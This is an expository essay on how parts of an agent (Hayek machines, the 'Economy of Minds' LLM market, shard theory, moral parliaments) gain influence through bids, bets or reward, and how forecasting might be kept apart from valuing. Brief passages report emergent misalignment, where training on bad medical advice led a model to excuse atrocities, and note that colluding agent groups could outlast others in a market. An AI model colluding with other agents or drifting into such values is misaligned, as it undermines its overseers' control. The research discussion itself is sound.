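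If a second cook could make the same dinner, the two would bid against each other until the price approached 10. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh explain that in equilibrium each part has an incentive to bid the total reward it can expect from that point on. A bid is therefore a kind of forecast, and a part that bids too much runs out of money. But forecasts of anything other than reward earn nothing unless they help a part act. Thrift's skill at predicting rain would be worthless here unless, say, it helped the shopping part choose a dry hour to go out.

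The reward determines which values gain weight in an internal market. If a designer rewards the agent for every pound it saves, kindness will go broke however well it forecasts, and thrift will go broke if the designer rewards gifts instead. Aims that don't affect the reward can still gain weight by accident. Suppose the best cook in a household likes fish, and the diners like fish and beef equally. As that cook wins more auctions, the household will eat more fish, although nobody has judged fish to be better. This is the original worry about forecasting, applied to usefulness.

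Such tastes can also spread. *Stochastic Market Games* (2022) explains that parts in Baum's design can invest in their descendants and later share in the profits. A successful cook could therefore start a line of cooks who all prefer fish.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest that "consumers" who bid for the states they want could replace the fixed reward. Other parts would then compete to bring about those states, and the consumers would pay them. This puts the values in one group of parts and the skills in another, but it only protects the values if the consumers' income doesn't depend on their skills. If consumers had to earn their income by forecasting, the influence of a value such as kindness would still depend on forecasting success.

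Hayek machines have been difficult to run. The 2001 paper *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* reports an attempt to reproduce one of Baum's later versions on puzzles about stacking coloured blocks. The reproduction solved small puzzles reliably, but on larger ones it became unstable or failed to find a solution within several days. New parts always won auctions by bidding slightly more than everyone else, which probably disrupted teams of parts that already worked.

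### An economy of language models

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) revived the Hayek machine with language models. The agents all use the same unchanging model and differ only in their prompts, which determine when an agent wakes up and what it does. At each step, the highest bidder among the awake agents acts, pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and collects any reward. The first agent to act pays the house. Agents also pay rent from time to time, and the system removes those that run out of money. It replaces them with altered copies of the richest agent and corrected versions of failed ones.

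The system sets each agent's bid the first time it wakes up, slightly above the highest bid among its awake rivals, and never changes it. If the highest rival bid is 0.20, the newcomer might enter at 0.21, win, and pay 0.21 to the previous agent. It gains 0.04 if the next winner pays it 0.25, and loses 0.06 if the next winner pays only 0.15. In these experiments an agent decides only whether to wake up, although *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) describes the agents as judging whether they are suited to a task and bidding accordingly.

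Qi and colleagues tested the system on five kinds of task. They limited each agent, for instance by allowing it only short answers or a single tool.

| Task | Economy of Minds | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems, using Llama 3.1 8B | 57.0% in the best run, 43.9% on average | 51.9% for one unrestricted agent |
| Financial research | 60.0%, up from 45.0% before training | 50.0% for the best alternatives |
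| Scientific research | 20.0% in the best run, 8.5% on average | 5.0% and 1.8% for a self-improving agent system |
| Chip design (energy used × time taken, lower is better) | 39.3 | 43.1 for one unrestricted agent, 80.2 for a specialised method |
| Cost of sending data between cloud regions (lower is better) | 657 in the best run, 673 on average | 930 for an evolutionary coding agent |

In mathematics, the market beat the unrestricted agent only in its best run, but its average of 43.9% was far above the 15.9% that the same limited agents scored before training. John reports that the researchers still plan to compare such societies with single models given the same computation, so it isn't yet clear whether a market is the best use of computing power.

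When the researchers removed the auctions from the financial system, its average score fell from 52.5% to 48.0%. Without copies of rich agents, it fell to 33.5%, and without corrected versions of failed agents, it fell to 26.0%. In this test, using wealth to decide which agents to copy or replace mattered more than using auctions to decide which agent should act.

Qi and colleagues also prove that in recurring situations, if payoffs are stable and good new agents keep arriving, the highest surviving bid ends up close to what the best available agent can expect to earn. The surviving bids thus become good forecasts even though no agent makes a forecast. But an agent that bids exactly its expected earnings only breaks even on average before rent, so rent slowly bankrupts it. To grow rich, an agent has to win auctions and earn more than it bids.

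An agent's wealth in this system therefore depends on how useful it is relative to a price it didn't set. Forecasting helps an agent only if it improves the agent's work. Broad ability doesn't guarantee success. When the researchers added an agent with all the financial tools, its line grew briefly and then shrank back to one agent, while two kinds of specialist grew to between five and eight agents each.

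Wealth also gives an agent less power here than in the bets on rain. A rich agent can't outbid a poor one, because bids are fixed, but it survives longer and the system may copy it. Each copy inherits much of the parent's prompt, including any quirks unrelated to the parent's success.

The researchers set the standard by choosing the reward. According to the web page for *Economy of Minds*, the reward in the cloud task is the fraction by which a program cuts costs below about $1,035, so a program that costs $657 earns about 0.37. An agent that pursued another aim would go broke if that aim cost it too much. A colluding group could last longer, because payments between its members cancel out and only its dealings with outsiders change its total wealth. John says Su would like future agents to propose changes to the market's rules. Agents that had grown rich under one standard could then help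 set the next one.

### Keeping promises

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, describe an agent that faces a long series of decisions, each with a reward between 0 and 1. For every decision, each part recommends an option and promises a reward. A part's bid is its promise or its wealth, whichever is smaller. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation, and that part's wealth changes as follows:

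new wealth = old wealth − bid + reward + allowance

The other parts receive only a small allowance. If a part with a wealth of 0.9 promises 0.8 and delivers 0.5, it has 0.6 left, plus its allowance. The next time it promises 0.8, it can bid only about 0.6, and a more reliable part may win.

Forecasting matters again in this design, but each part only has to forecast its own results. Suppose the agent can take a known payment or a bet that pays 1 if a distant binary digit of π is 1 and nothing if it is 0. No part can calculate the digit in time, but a part that recommends the bet and promises slightly less than 0.5 will keep its promises on average. The agent therefore learns to bet when the known payment is below 0.5 and to take the payment when it is above.

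Kindness could do well in such a market even if its rain forecasts were wrong every day, as long as it accurately estimated how much reward its gifts usually earned. It wouldn't have to predict what would have happened if the agent had saved the money, because the theory defines rewards only for the options the agent actually takes.

A part that promises exactly what it delivers breaks even, apart from its allowance, and one that delivers more than it promises gains wealth. A part's wealth limits how large a promise the agent will believe from it. Since no promise can exceed 1, wealth above 1 has no effect on the auction. Even if thrift had 420 times as much wealth as kindness, kindness would win if it made the better offer and had enough wealth to back it. This auction therefore couldn't produce the lopsided agent that the bets on rain did.

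The theory also protects parts with bad records. If a part keeps promising more than the agent expects to get, the agent must keep testing it, and may keep rejecting it only if the part's total shortfall grows without limit. The allowance pays for these tests. In one version, part i receives 1/(n · i²) in round n. Each part's allowance adds up without limit over time, although the total paid to all parts each round shrinks towards zero. This protection can be extremely slow, since the tenth part would need more than 10³⁴ rounds to save 0.8 from its allowance alone.

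As in the Hayek machine, the standard comes from outside. If the reward counts only money saved, a part that favors kindness can honestly promise little and will rarely get to act. Oesterheld and colleagues also limit their theory to the reward from the current decision, so a part that fixes the roof today to prevent a leak next winter would get no credit for preventing the leak. In a Hayek machine, that part might sell its position to one that valued a sound roof.

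### When a goal is a prediction

All the designs so far separate what a part predicts from what it wants. Active inference, a theory of mind and behaviour from neuroscience, treats them as the same thing. In this theory, an agent gives high probability to the observations it wants and acts to make them happen. Lee and colleagues build on this idea by measuring a part's welfare by the logarithm of its own probabilities.

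Suppose two parts of an agent have equal weight. Both strongly expect, and therefore want, to stay in tonight. If they go out, one leans towards dancing and the other towards chess. The first gives dancing a probability of 10%, and the second gives it 0.1%. Lee and colleagues combine such parts by logarithmic pooling, which multiplies the square roots of these probabilities to get 1%. Rescaling so that all the options add up to 100% raises this to 1.1%. Linear pooling averages the probabilities instead.

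| | Dancing part | Chess part | Logarithmic pool | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in | 89.9% | 89.9% | 97.8% | 89.9% |
| Dancing | 10% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.05% |
| Chess | 0.1% | 10% | 1.1% | 5.05% |
| Expected welfare of each part | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.20 | −0.56 |

Two parts can both gain from a logarithmic pool and both lose from a linear one. Lee and colleagues prove that with three or more outcomes, some groups of parts can all gain from logarithmic pooling. Linear pooling can never benefit one part without harming another, since the weighted sum of the parts' gains can't be positive. This is because, when outcomes follow one part's distribution, no other distribution earns a better average log score than that part's own.

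Everyone gaining is also impossible with only two outcomes. If a part gives saving the probability p and the pool gives it x, the part's gain is

(x − p) · log(p / (1 − p))

If two equally weighted parts give saving 80% and 20%, the pool gives it 50% and both lose about 0.42. If they give saving 60% and 90%, the pool gives it about 79%. The first part gains 0.08, but the second loses 0.25 because the pool gives saving less weight than the second part did.

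Calling the result for the evening out a gain is odd. Each part's chance of its own pastime fell from 10% to about 1%, which is an improvement under the theory because both parts most expected to stay in. But someone who stays in nine nights out of ten may do so out of habit, even though they would prefer to go dancing.

The same confusion makes it hard to say what forecasting well means. Lee and colleagues say that log scores encourage an agent to match its probabilities to what happens, but also that a hungry agent may give food a high probability because it wants food. Suppose a hungry part gives dinner a 90% chance every night, but dinner arrives on only 30% of nights. Its average log score is −1.64. It could raise this to −0.61 by lowering its forecast to 30%, but according to the theory it would then prefer to go without dinner. Or it could keep its forecast and raise its score to −0.33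 by making dinner arrive on 90% of nights.

As with the addict's craving, a part's record would improve if it had more power, but here the part could also improve its record by giving up its aim. If weight depended on such records, parts would gain weight when the world already matched their wishes. For example, kindness would lose influence in a stingy society simply because people there were stingy.

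Lee and colleagues avoid this result by fixing the weights in advance. They mention that statisticians often choose pooling weights by forecasting score, which makes sense for weather forecasts but would cause this problem for parts whose forecasts are also their goals. The weight changes they study come from training or prompting. Suppose a developer gives a helpful persona in a language model substantially more weight while keeping the model's overall behaviour almost the same. Lee and colleagues prove that, to a first approximation, some persona that pulls in the opposite direction must also gain weight, unless other personas that pull in the helpful direction lose some.

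The designs differ in what they reward, and so in which aims gain influence.

| Design | What makes a part rich | Do its aims gain weight too? | Who or what sets the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | Spotting wrong or inconsistent prices | No, because traders make no decisions for the agent | Mathematical proof |
| Hayek machine | Earning more from rewards and resale than it bids | Yes, if they raise the reward or don't affect it | The designer's reward, or consumers' spending |
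| Economy of Minds | Earning more than a bid fixed on entry | Yes, mainly through survival and copying | The researchers' task scores |
| Bounded inductive agents | Delivering more reward than it promised | Only up to a limit, since wealth above 1 adds no influence | The designer's reward |
| Lee and colleagues' pools | Nothing, because there is no wealth | Aims and forecasts are the same, and the weights are given | Whoever or whatever fixes the weights |

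## Whether the drives described by shard theory hold separate beliefs

Designers created the parts of the internal markets, gave them currency and decided what to pay them for. Shard theory is about brains and neural networks where nobody did this. Its drives form as a by-product of learning, and past rewards determine their weight. If all the drives in a mind share one set of beliefs, they make the same forecasts, so no drive can gain weight by forecasting better than another.

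### How a drive forms

Turner and Pope's main example is a baby who comes to like juice. The baby gets some juice in its mouth, and an inborn circuit responds to the sugar with a reward. Credit assignment strengthens the computations that led to the reward, such as a reflex to grab a pouch in plain view and drink from it. The reflex then fires more readily whenever the baby sees a pouch, which is the beginning of a juice shard.

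Meanwhile, the baby's brain is learning to predict what it will sense next, and in doing so it builds a world model of where things are and what leads to what. One day the model represents a juice pouch behind the baby, out of sight. The baby happens to turn round, sees the pouch, grabs it and drinks. The reward strengthens the turn as well as the grab, so in future, believing that there is juice behind it is enough to make the baby turn. The drive is now attached to juice as the world model represents it, rather than to a particular sight or to reward itself.

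Simple planning develops in the same way. When a routine predicts which movement will bring juice into view and then makes that movement, the resulting reward strengthens the routine. By now the baby has other drives too, such as an interest in friendly adults. A baby that turns towards the juice, then towards an adult, then back again, gets neither, so learning favours coherent plans. Turner and Pope describe the drives as bidding for such plans. An active juice shard pushes the planner in ways that have led to juice before, for instance by calling up a memory of drinking it, but doesn't search for plans itself.

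In December 2022, the AI researcher Lawrence Chan condensed shard theory into nine theses. A later forum discussion, *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, starts from these theses. Chan sympathised with the approach but had reservations about every thesis. The theory has no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one in a given agent. It also doesn't specify what form the bids take, how much weight each shard has or how the planner combines the bids.

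### Weight without forecasts

A short introduction titled *shard theory* comes closest to a rule for how much a shard counts, though the rule includes nothing about forecasts. When a shard earns reinforcement, the circuits that implement it grow stronger, and it becomes more likely to trigger in similar situations.

Chan sketches a toy version in which each shard produces a number, and the chance that the agent follows a shard is proportional to the exponential of its number. If two shards have the numbers a and b, the odds of following the first rather than the second are e^(a − b) to 1. If a and b start equal, and rewards then raise a by 0.1 a day while b stays the same, the odds after 50 days are about 148 to 1.

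Betting and reinforcement both add to the logarithm of the odds, so reinforcement can make an agent as lopsided as betting can, and as quickly. But the amount added depends on the two parts' forecasts in betting and on reward in reinforcement.

Endorsement has no direct role either, since a person can disapprove of a sweet tooth and still have one. But both forecasting and endorsement can matter a great deal indirectly. Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher with a related theory of the brain, gives the example of never having wanted cocaine. Byrnes expects that taking it would lead to addiction and doesn't want to be addicted, so he has never taken it. Because the drug has never produced a reward, no craving for it has formed.

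### Juice in the kitchen, a friend in the garden

"The Shard Theory of Human Values" guesses that even the most advanced shards won't have private world models to consult separately from the other shards. It tries to avoid suggesting that the head is full of little people. If an agent puts the chance of rain at 55%, thrift and kindness both act on that estimate. Neither can gain weight at the other's expense by forecasting better, just as the weights in Critch's theorem stay fixed when the parties share their beliefs. In shard theory the weights can still change because rewards keep arriving, and the accuracy of the shared beliefs affects which rewards arrive.

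Suppose a child has a juice drive of strength 5 and a friendship drive of strength 8. Every afternoon the child can look either for juice in the kitchen or for a friend in the garden. There is juice on nine days out of ten, and a friend comes on five days out of ten. The theory leaves open how bids work, so assume each drive bids its strength multiplied by its plan's chance of success in the shared world model. Each success adds 0.1 to the strength of the drive that led to it.

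If the child knows only that the friend comes half the time, friendship bids 0.5 × 8 = 4 and juice bids 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the child goes to the kitchen every day. If the child has worked out which days the friend comes, friendship bids 8 on those days and nothing on the others, and the child divides the afternoons equally between the friend and the juice.

| What the child's world model contains | Trips to the kitchen in ten days | Trips to the garden | Juice drive afterwards | Friendship drive afterwards |
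|---|---|---|---|---|
| The friend comes half the time | 10 | 0 | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Which days the friend comes | 5 | 5 | 5.45 | 8.5 |

The figures for juice are averages. Friendship gains from the better forecasts even though it has no forecasts of its own, and juice loses influence although it had the same information. The first child may also stay ignorant, because a child who never goes to the garden can't learn when the friend is there. Better predictions of something that affected neither plan, such as the weather in another country, would have changed nothing. The child resembles a Hayek machine in this respect, since forecasting helps there only if it leads to reward.

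### Aims that are easy to predict

The example suggests that this kind of learning favours drives whose objects the world model can predict well. A friend, who has moods and plans, is harder to predict than a juice pouch, which stays where someone put it. Likewise, an agent can watch its savings grow, but the effects of a gift to a distant charity are hard to foresee and may never become visible. Thrift could therefore gain weight over kindness even if both relied on the same beliefs and those beliefs were as good as the evidence allowed. This worry differs from the one about betting because kindness would lose weight for having results that are hard to predict, even if nobody had predicted them badly. Hard-to-predict results are no better a reason than bad predictions to care less about other people.

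Foresight can also help one drive at another's expense. Chan describes a drive to be healthy that steers a person away from a sweet shop. The drive for sweets never fires, so it is never rewarded, and over time it loses influence to the drive for health. This is part of the reasoning behind the thesis that "agentic shards", which pursue a goal strategically in every context, will end up in control. The drive for health has to predict what would trigger the drive for sweets, but it doesn't have to be better at forecasting. Both could draw on the same knowledge of where the shop is, but the drive for sweets can't use it because that drive is active only when sweets are near.

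### Beliefs that only some drives use

The guess about private world models is open to challenge. People remember bad things about their lives more easily when they are upset, and different moods tend to activate different drives. So different beliefs may be at work depending on which drive is active. One reply to the guess builds on the work of the neuroscientists Michael Shadlen and Daphna Shohamy, who suggest that people choose between options by retrieving memories of what such options were like. The memories sit in separate networks and have to take turns at a bottleneck, which is why deciding takes time. In this reply, each network counts as a miniature world model. One network holds the information that juice tastes sweet, and another holds occasions when adults expected a thank-you.

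This would give drives different beliefs, but mostly about different things. A bet needs two parts that give different probabilities to the same event, and the juice network has no beliefs about when to say thank you. Moods come closer to producing a real disagreement. A person might put the chance that a friend will turn up at 80% when cheerful and 40% when miserable. To settle a bet between the two moods, something in the brain would have to remember both figures, compare them with what the friend did, and strengthen the drives that were active when the better forecast was made. Shard theory has no such step, though Sotala's model has room for one, because in it a subsystem's past success in predicting can strengthen its bids.

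### The gap between reflexes and agents

Ngo has complained that shard theory is neither a theory nor a hypothesis, and that it mostly restates what many machine learning researchers already assume, that a neural network is a set of heuristics. Ngo thinks the useful question is how heuristics combine into larger, increasingly goal-directed parts. Ngo's example is that ordinary moral drives, such as caring about other people's welfare, can merge into a single utilitarian part that weighs all consequences. Turner and Pope play down such strongly goal-directed parts, estimating that most shards optimise only as much as a bacterium or a thermostat does.

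Another critic objects that shard theory skips the middle of its explanation. The theory was supposed to explain how a bag of heuristics turns into an agent. It starts with rules such as "if there is a diamond nearby, go to it" and ends with competing parts that have their own beliefs and desires and negotiate with one another. The critic says this leaves unexplained how the parts themselves became agents.

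Turner replied that the gap is substantial but smaller than this suggests. The story of the baby fills part of it by explaining how reflexes become attached to a world model, how planning routines get reinforced and how learning removes dithering. Turner also rejected the comparison with a set of heuristics, because it usually suggests many shallow rules side by side, while shards are supposed to interlock and build on one another until they produce intelligence. But Turner conceded that the theory doesn't yet explain how conflicts between the drives are resolved.

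The answer matters for forecasting because a drive as simple as a thermostat has no beliefs to bet on, while Ngo's utilitarian part would have opinions about almost everything. If drives stay simple and rely on a common planner, their weights should depend on reward alone. If some of them grow into agents with their own beliefs, betting could become a concern again late in development, starting with the most powerful parts. A contributor to the discussion of chain-of-thought agents thinks shard theory describes animals and current language models fairly well, but expects more intelligent and reflective systems to become more coherent, perhaps by pursuing whichever goals win a complicated competition. Shard theory doesn't rule this out.

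### Goals in maze-solving networks

To test directly whether drives hold separate beliefs, researchers would need to find two drives in one trained network, measure the probability each gives to the same event, and check whether the more accurate drive gains weight when rewards are equal. The experiments so far fall well short of this, so the evidence is thin. They do show that trained networks can have several goals and give some idea of how those goals gain strength.

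*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, including Turner, 2023) provided the early evidence. The network had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose, three distances predicted its choice 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing cheese. One of them, the straight-line distance from the point of choice to the cheese, mattered even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps, as if the network's tendency to go to the cheese depended partly on how close it was.

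About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked where the cheese was. The researchers replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. The network's most likely move at the point of choice changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Raising just one of 32,768 activations often sent the network to a spot with no cheese.

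In effect, the researchers had given the network a false belief about where the cheese was. The network went to the location indicated by the transplanted activity when it was near the corner, and ignored it when it was far away. The same signal therefore influenced both where the cheese drive steered the network and whether it overrode the corner-seeking drive. A world model shared by both drives would produce this result, but so would a cheese drive that had its own map and pushed less hard when the cheese seemed farther away. The experiment doesn't show whether the corner-seeking drive used the signal too.

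Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how such goals build up. They trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then retrained copies of them on a second object. They tested 108 agents on all 276 pairs of objects from a set that included colours and shapes no agent had trained on, with 100 runs per pair. Training did not require agents to have consistent preferences between these unfamiliar objects. Yet a single score for each object predicted which of two an agent would choose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs.

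Goals from the first stage survived the second. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and the new one less. Brown and Young explain this by treating an object's value as the sum of the values of its features. Training raises those values until the total reaches a fixed level. Suppose that level is 8 and the agent learns every feature equally fast. Training on a red diamond brings red and diamond to 4 each. A red cross then starts at 4 because it is red, so it needs only 4 more. Red rises to 6 and cross to 2, while diamond stays at 4. An agent trained only on the red cross would have valued the cross shape at 4.

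In Brown and Young's full model, features also differ in how quickly the agent learns them, and learning one can affect another. With 57 fitted parameters for 298 agents, the model predicted preferences from training history alone. When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of training did almost as well, so the order probably mattered less than the example suggests. The full model includes no measure of how well anything forecasts, so its success fits the claim that weight comes from reinforcement. But the agents were small networks with one or two stages of training, and Brown and Young did not look for beliefs in them.

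### Characters in language models

Research on language models bears more directly on whether drives hold separate beliefs, because a model can play characters who disagree about the facts. A character is not a shard, but it combines values with opinions. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play 15 characters from the past, including Darwin, and used false claims that people of the character's time believed, such as that light travels through a luminiferous aether. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, measured how far the model treated each claim as true, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. The researchers also had the model assert a claim, challenged it, and tested whether it would reason from the claim later.

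They compared three kinds of training. The first trained the model on 300 answers in character. The second, a deeper kind called character training, taught the model a written description of the character's voice and outlook, then trained it on its own descriptions of itself. The third trained the model on bad medical advice, which produced "emergent misalignment", where a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. The results below are for Llama 3.3 70B.

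| Training | Rise in the probe's score for false claims | Claims defended when challenged | Claims used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The third row uses different claims. Its probe score is for claims that deny or excuse historical atrocities, but its other two figures cover a wider range of statements.

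After the lightest training, the model sounded like Darwin but often took back Darwin's mistakes when challenged, while staying in character. The character seems to draw on the same knowledge as the rest of the model, much as the guess about shards would suggest. The other two kinds of training changed more than the way the model talked. Emergent misalignment is the most striking case, because training the model to give harmful advice changed what it treated as true about history. Values and beliefs can evidently change together, but this doesn't show that one part of the model acquired beliefs that another part lacked. The probe may also be measuring how plausible a statement sounds. Its scores only weakly predicted which claims a model would defend, with a correlation of 0.21.

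Training a model to react in a certain way can also instil a belief. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that models trained to believe they were worthless became less likely to state a need of their own than models trained to believe they were worthy. The difference was between 12.5 and 15.3 percentage points in four of the sets of models. If rewards can instil beliefs in this way, a drive might acquire beliefs as it gains strength. But the trained belief affected tasks unrelated to the training, which suggests that it had spread beyond a single drive.

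A network might not need separate world models to keep conflicting beliefs apart. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) examines how language models handle a flower that is red in reality but purple in a portrait. It argues that they use one shared mechanism for portraits, memories, hypothetical cases and other people's beliefs. Perhaps the same mechanism could store each drive's beliefs separately, though nobody has shown that it does.

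The values themselves seem to be only partly separable. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) uses a common set of internal measurements to represent conflicts between pairs of values in five language models. Measurements for individual values predicted how the models would handle pairs that the researchers had not used to fit those measurements, especially when helpfulness or autonomy was involved. The method failed for some other pairs. It measures which value takes priority and doesn't test whether the values come with different forecasts.

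Even where characters differ in outlook, their differences may be hard to bet on. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave eight models a one-sentence identity and then two questionnaires. Telling a model that it was an AI agent or a philosopher made no difference to how good, safe, enticing or alive it rated the world, and telling it that it was a tax accountant made little difference. The identities had more effect on answers to a broader survey of 42 questions. The philosopher leaned towards a spiritual view of reality, and the accountant towards hierarchical authority. The identity of an accountant who helps clients evade tax changed the most answers, and models given it also rated the world as less good and less safe. Forecasts of accidents or thefts could partly test whether the world is safe. But no observation would settle whether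 reality is spiritual or authority should be hierarchical, so a character could hold either view without gaining or losing weight through bets.

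## Ways to keep forecasting and valuing apart

The simplest way to stop forecasts from affecting values is to give an agent one set of beliefs and one fixed standard for judging outcomes. A basic chess program, for example, searches through possible moves and scores the resulting positions with a formula that its programmers wrote. The search never changes that formula. An agent whose parts each have their own beliefs and aims needs some other arrangement. Theorists have suggested several, and each involves a tradeoff.

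### Shared forecasts, fixed values

The thrift and kindness parts could keep betting about rain with a currency that determines only their influence on the next forecast. When deciding what to do, the agent would use the market's forecast but still give each part's aims their original weight of one half. The restricted Pareto principle from the duel paper leads to the same kind of arrangement, with one set of weights for beliefs and another for tastes.

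After 100 typical days, the forecast of rain has improved from 55% to 58.8%, as it did when wealth determined weight. But the agent still gives its ten pounds away whenever the gift is worth more to kindness than saving is to thrift, rather than only when it is worth 7.5 times as much.

The parts lose the chance to make bets that they both want. Alice and Bob each expect 20 from a robot with fixed weights, compared with 27 from the bet on the colour of the cake. Thrift and kindness give up a similar bet on the weather. These losses are real only if the parts' conflicting estimates deserve respect. If both parts adopt the market's forecast, they no longer disagree and have no reason to bet against each other.

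Fixed weights also give the parts a reason to bluff. Suppose kindness favors helping at an outdoor soup kitchen, and the agent goes unless the forecast chance of rain is above 57%. Once thrift has 80% of the betting currency, honest bets put the forecast at 58% and the agent stays at home. If kindness bets as though the chance of rain were 40%, the forecast drops to 56% and the agent goes out. Bluffing makes kindness fall behind thrift in currency about four times as fast as honest betting, because the relative entropy of its stated forecast rises from 0.0201 to 0.0811. Kindness can therefore bluff only for a while, and in a larger market other parts could profit by betting against it. Even so, a part's aims can distort the agent's beliefs when fixed weights prevent its forecasts from changing the agent's values.

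### Votes for values, bets for beliefs

In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes a similar separation for governments. Voters would keep deciding what a nation should aim for, while betting markets would work out how to get it. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare that officials could calculate afterwards. They might start with GDP and add things like health, leisure and the environment. A proposal would become law when a market clearly estimated that it would raise expected welfare. Speculators would bet separately on what welfare will be if the proposal passes and if it fails, and the market would cancel any bet whose condition wasn't met.

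Hanson also considers putting the best forecasters in charge, but rejects the idea because they might serve their own interests and, once in power, would soon stop being the relevant experts. The same objection applies to thrift's rise, since accurate forecasts about rain give it power over money. In an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, Hanson describes democracy as a system for combining values joined to a system for combining information, and thinks only the second needs replacing.

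Thrift and kindness might vote that a pound that reaches someone in need is worth £1.25 in savings. If the market expects £9 of a £10 gift to arrive, the gift scores 11.25 and saving scores 10, so the agent gives. If later bets show that only £7 would arrive, the gift scores 8.75 and the agent saves. The new forecast changes what the agent does but not the £1.25 figure, which would stay the same even if thrift won all of kindness's currency by predicting deliveries better.

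The agent can bet only on a measure that it can check later. A part that values kindness may care whether a friend feels less alone, which is harder to check than whether money arrived. The economist Tyler Cowen has also doubted that values and beliefs can be separated so easily. The £1.25 figure gives one reason for doubt, because the parts probably chose it partly on a belief about how badly the recipients need money, and the market should be judging that belief. They could vote on the value of a meal or a month of good health instead, but those figures would depend on further beliefs. Voting on more basic values reduces the overlap between values and beliefs but makes the measure harder to calculate.

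### The moral parliament

In March 2025, Ngo suggested a comparable division of labour within a single mind. Its parts would forecast observations through a prediction market, compete for control of actions in an auction, and settle values by voting. Ngo argues that a prediction market can't settle values because values have no ground truth.

Actions need to be chosen by auction because the steps of a plan have to be coordinated. A part of the agent that expects a dinner party can profit by predicting any detail of it, but a part that wants one has to make the shopping, the cooking and the invitations all happen. Ngo suggests something like the auction that Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer designed.

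For the vote, Ngo draws on Newberry and Ord's *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021). Newberry and Ord propose that a person unsure which moral theory is true should decide what to do by imagining a parliament, in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates bargain, trade votes and propose compromises, and then each casts one ballot. Under the voting rule that Newberry and Ord favour, an option's chance of winning equals its share of the ballots.

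Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing dinner. She has 40% credence in a theory that counts only human welfare, which favours the pork pie because she would enjoy it most. She has 30% credence in a theory that also counts vertebrates and favours linguine with clams, and 10% in one that counts all animals and favours lentil curry. The remaining 20% is in a flat ban on pork. If Kira followed the single most likely theory, she would eat the pie. In the parliament, most delegates strongly oppose the pie, and a few strongly oppose the clams. No delegate strongly opposes the curry, so Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to agree on it, though few would rank it first.

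The lottery gives even a large majority a reason to compromise. Suppose thrift has 90% of the ballots and kindness has 10%, and each gets utility equal to the square root of the money that goes to its cause, so the first pounds matter most. Under ordinary majority voting, all £10 would go to thrift. Under the lottery, thrift's expected utility is 0.9 × √10 ≈ 2.85, the same as from a certain £8.10. Kindness's is 0.1 × √10 ≈ 0.32, the same as from a certain 10p. Both therefore do better under any deal that gives kindness between 10p and £1.90. If every pound mattered equally, no compromise would make both better off than the lottery.

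Ngo likes this rule partly because its randomness avoids Arrow's theorem, which shows that no fixed method of combining rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. The rule also encourages parts to form coalitions. And since the vote produces probabilities for different outcomes, the agent can score a plan by how closely its results match those probabilities. But Ngo warns that the rule rewards threats. For example, the part that values kindness might first demand that the agent give away its rent money, so that giving away £1.90 looks moderate.

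Ngo's summary leaves out a change that Newberry and Ord make to the rule. They worry that the lottery will sometimes pick an option that almost everyone rejects, so their delegates bargain and vote as if a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes wins. The delegates must not know this, or the majority would stop compromising. Newberry and Ord can stipulate this ignorance because their delegates are imaginary, and they admit that real politicians would eventually see through the trick. Parts of a mind that learn from experience probably would too. An agent built from such parts would have to actually run the lottery and accept its result, even when almost every part rejects it.

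Counting ballots this way can also produce a cycle in which every option loses to another. Suppose a third part, comfort, joins thrift and kindness, and each has a third of the delegates. Thrift ranks saving first, then giving, then spending. Kindness ranks giving first, then spending, then saving. Comfort ranks spending first, then saving, then giving. In separate votes, saving beats giving, giving beats spending and spending beats saving, each by two to one. Newberry and Ord call this a major defect. A series of separate votes can even leave every part worse off than another series would have. A single enormous vote on all of the agent's decisions would solve the problem, but no agent could work out the result.

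### Honest parts and efficient outcomes

Voting is one piece of Ngo's larger theory, which treats an agent made of parts as an incentive-compatible decision procedure, meaning that no part does better by lying or breaking the rules. Ngo objects to maximising a weighted average of the parts' utilities because that requires finding out the utilities, and the parts could lie about them. Ngo's example of a better procedure is "I cut, you choose", where the part that cuts the cake does best by cutting it fairly, and nobody has to ask what it wants.

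Sudhir, one of the two researchers who set out the rule of the Hayek machine, thinks this definition rules out nothing. Suppose an agent divides £10 between two parts in proportion to what each claims to need, up to a maximum claim of £20. Each part claims £20 whatever it needs, and each gets £5. The agent could instead ask each part what it really needs, then enter a claim of £20 for it whatever the answer. No part would then gain by lying, but each would still get £5. Economists call the general result the revelation principle. For any procedure, there is an incentive-compatible one that produces the same outcomes, because the new procedure can make the parts' false claims for them.

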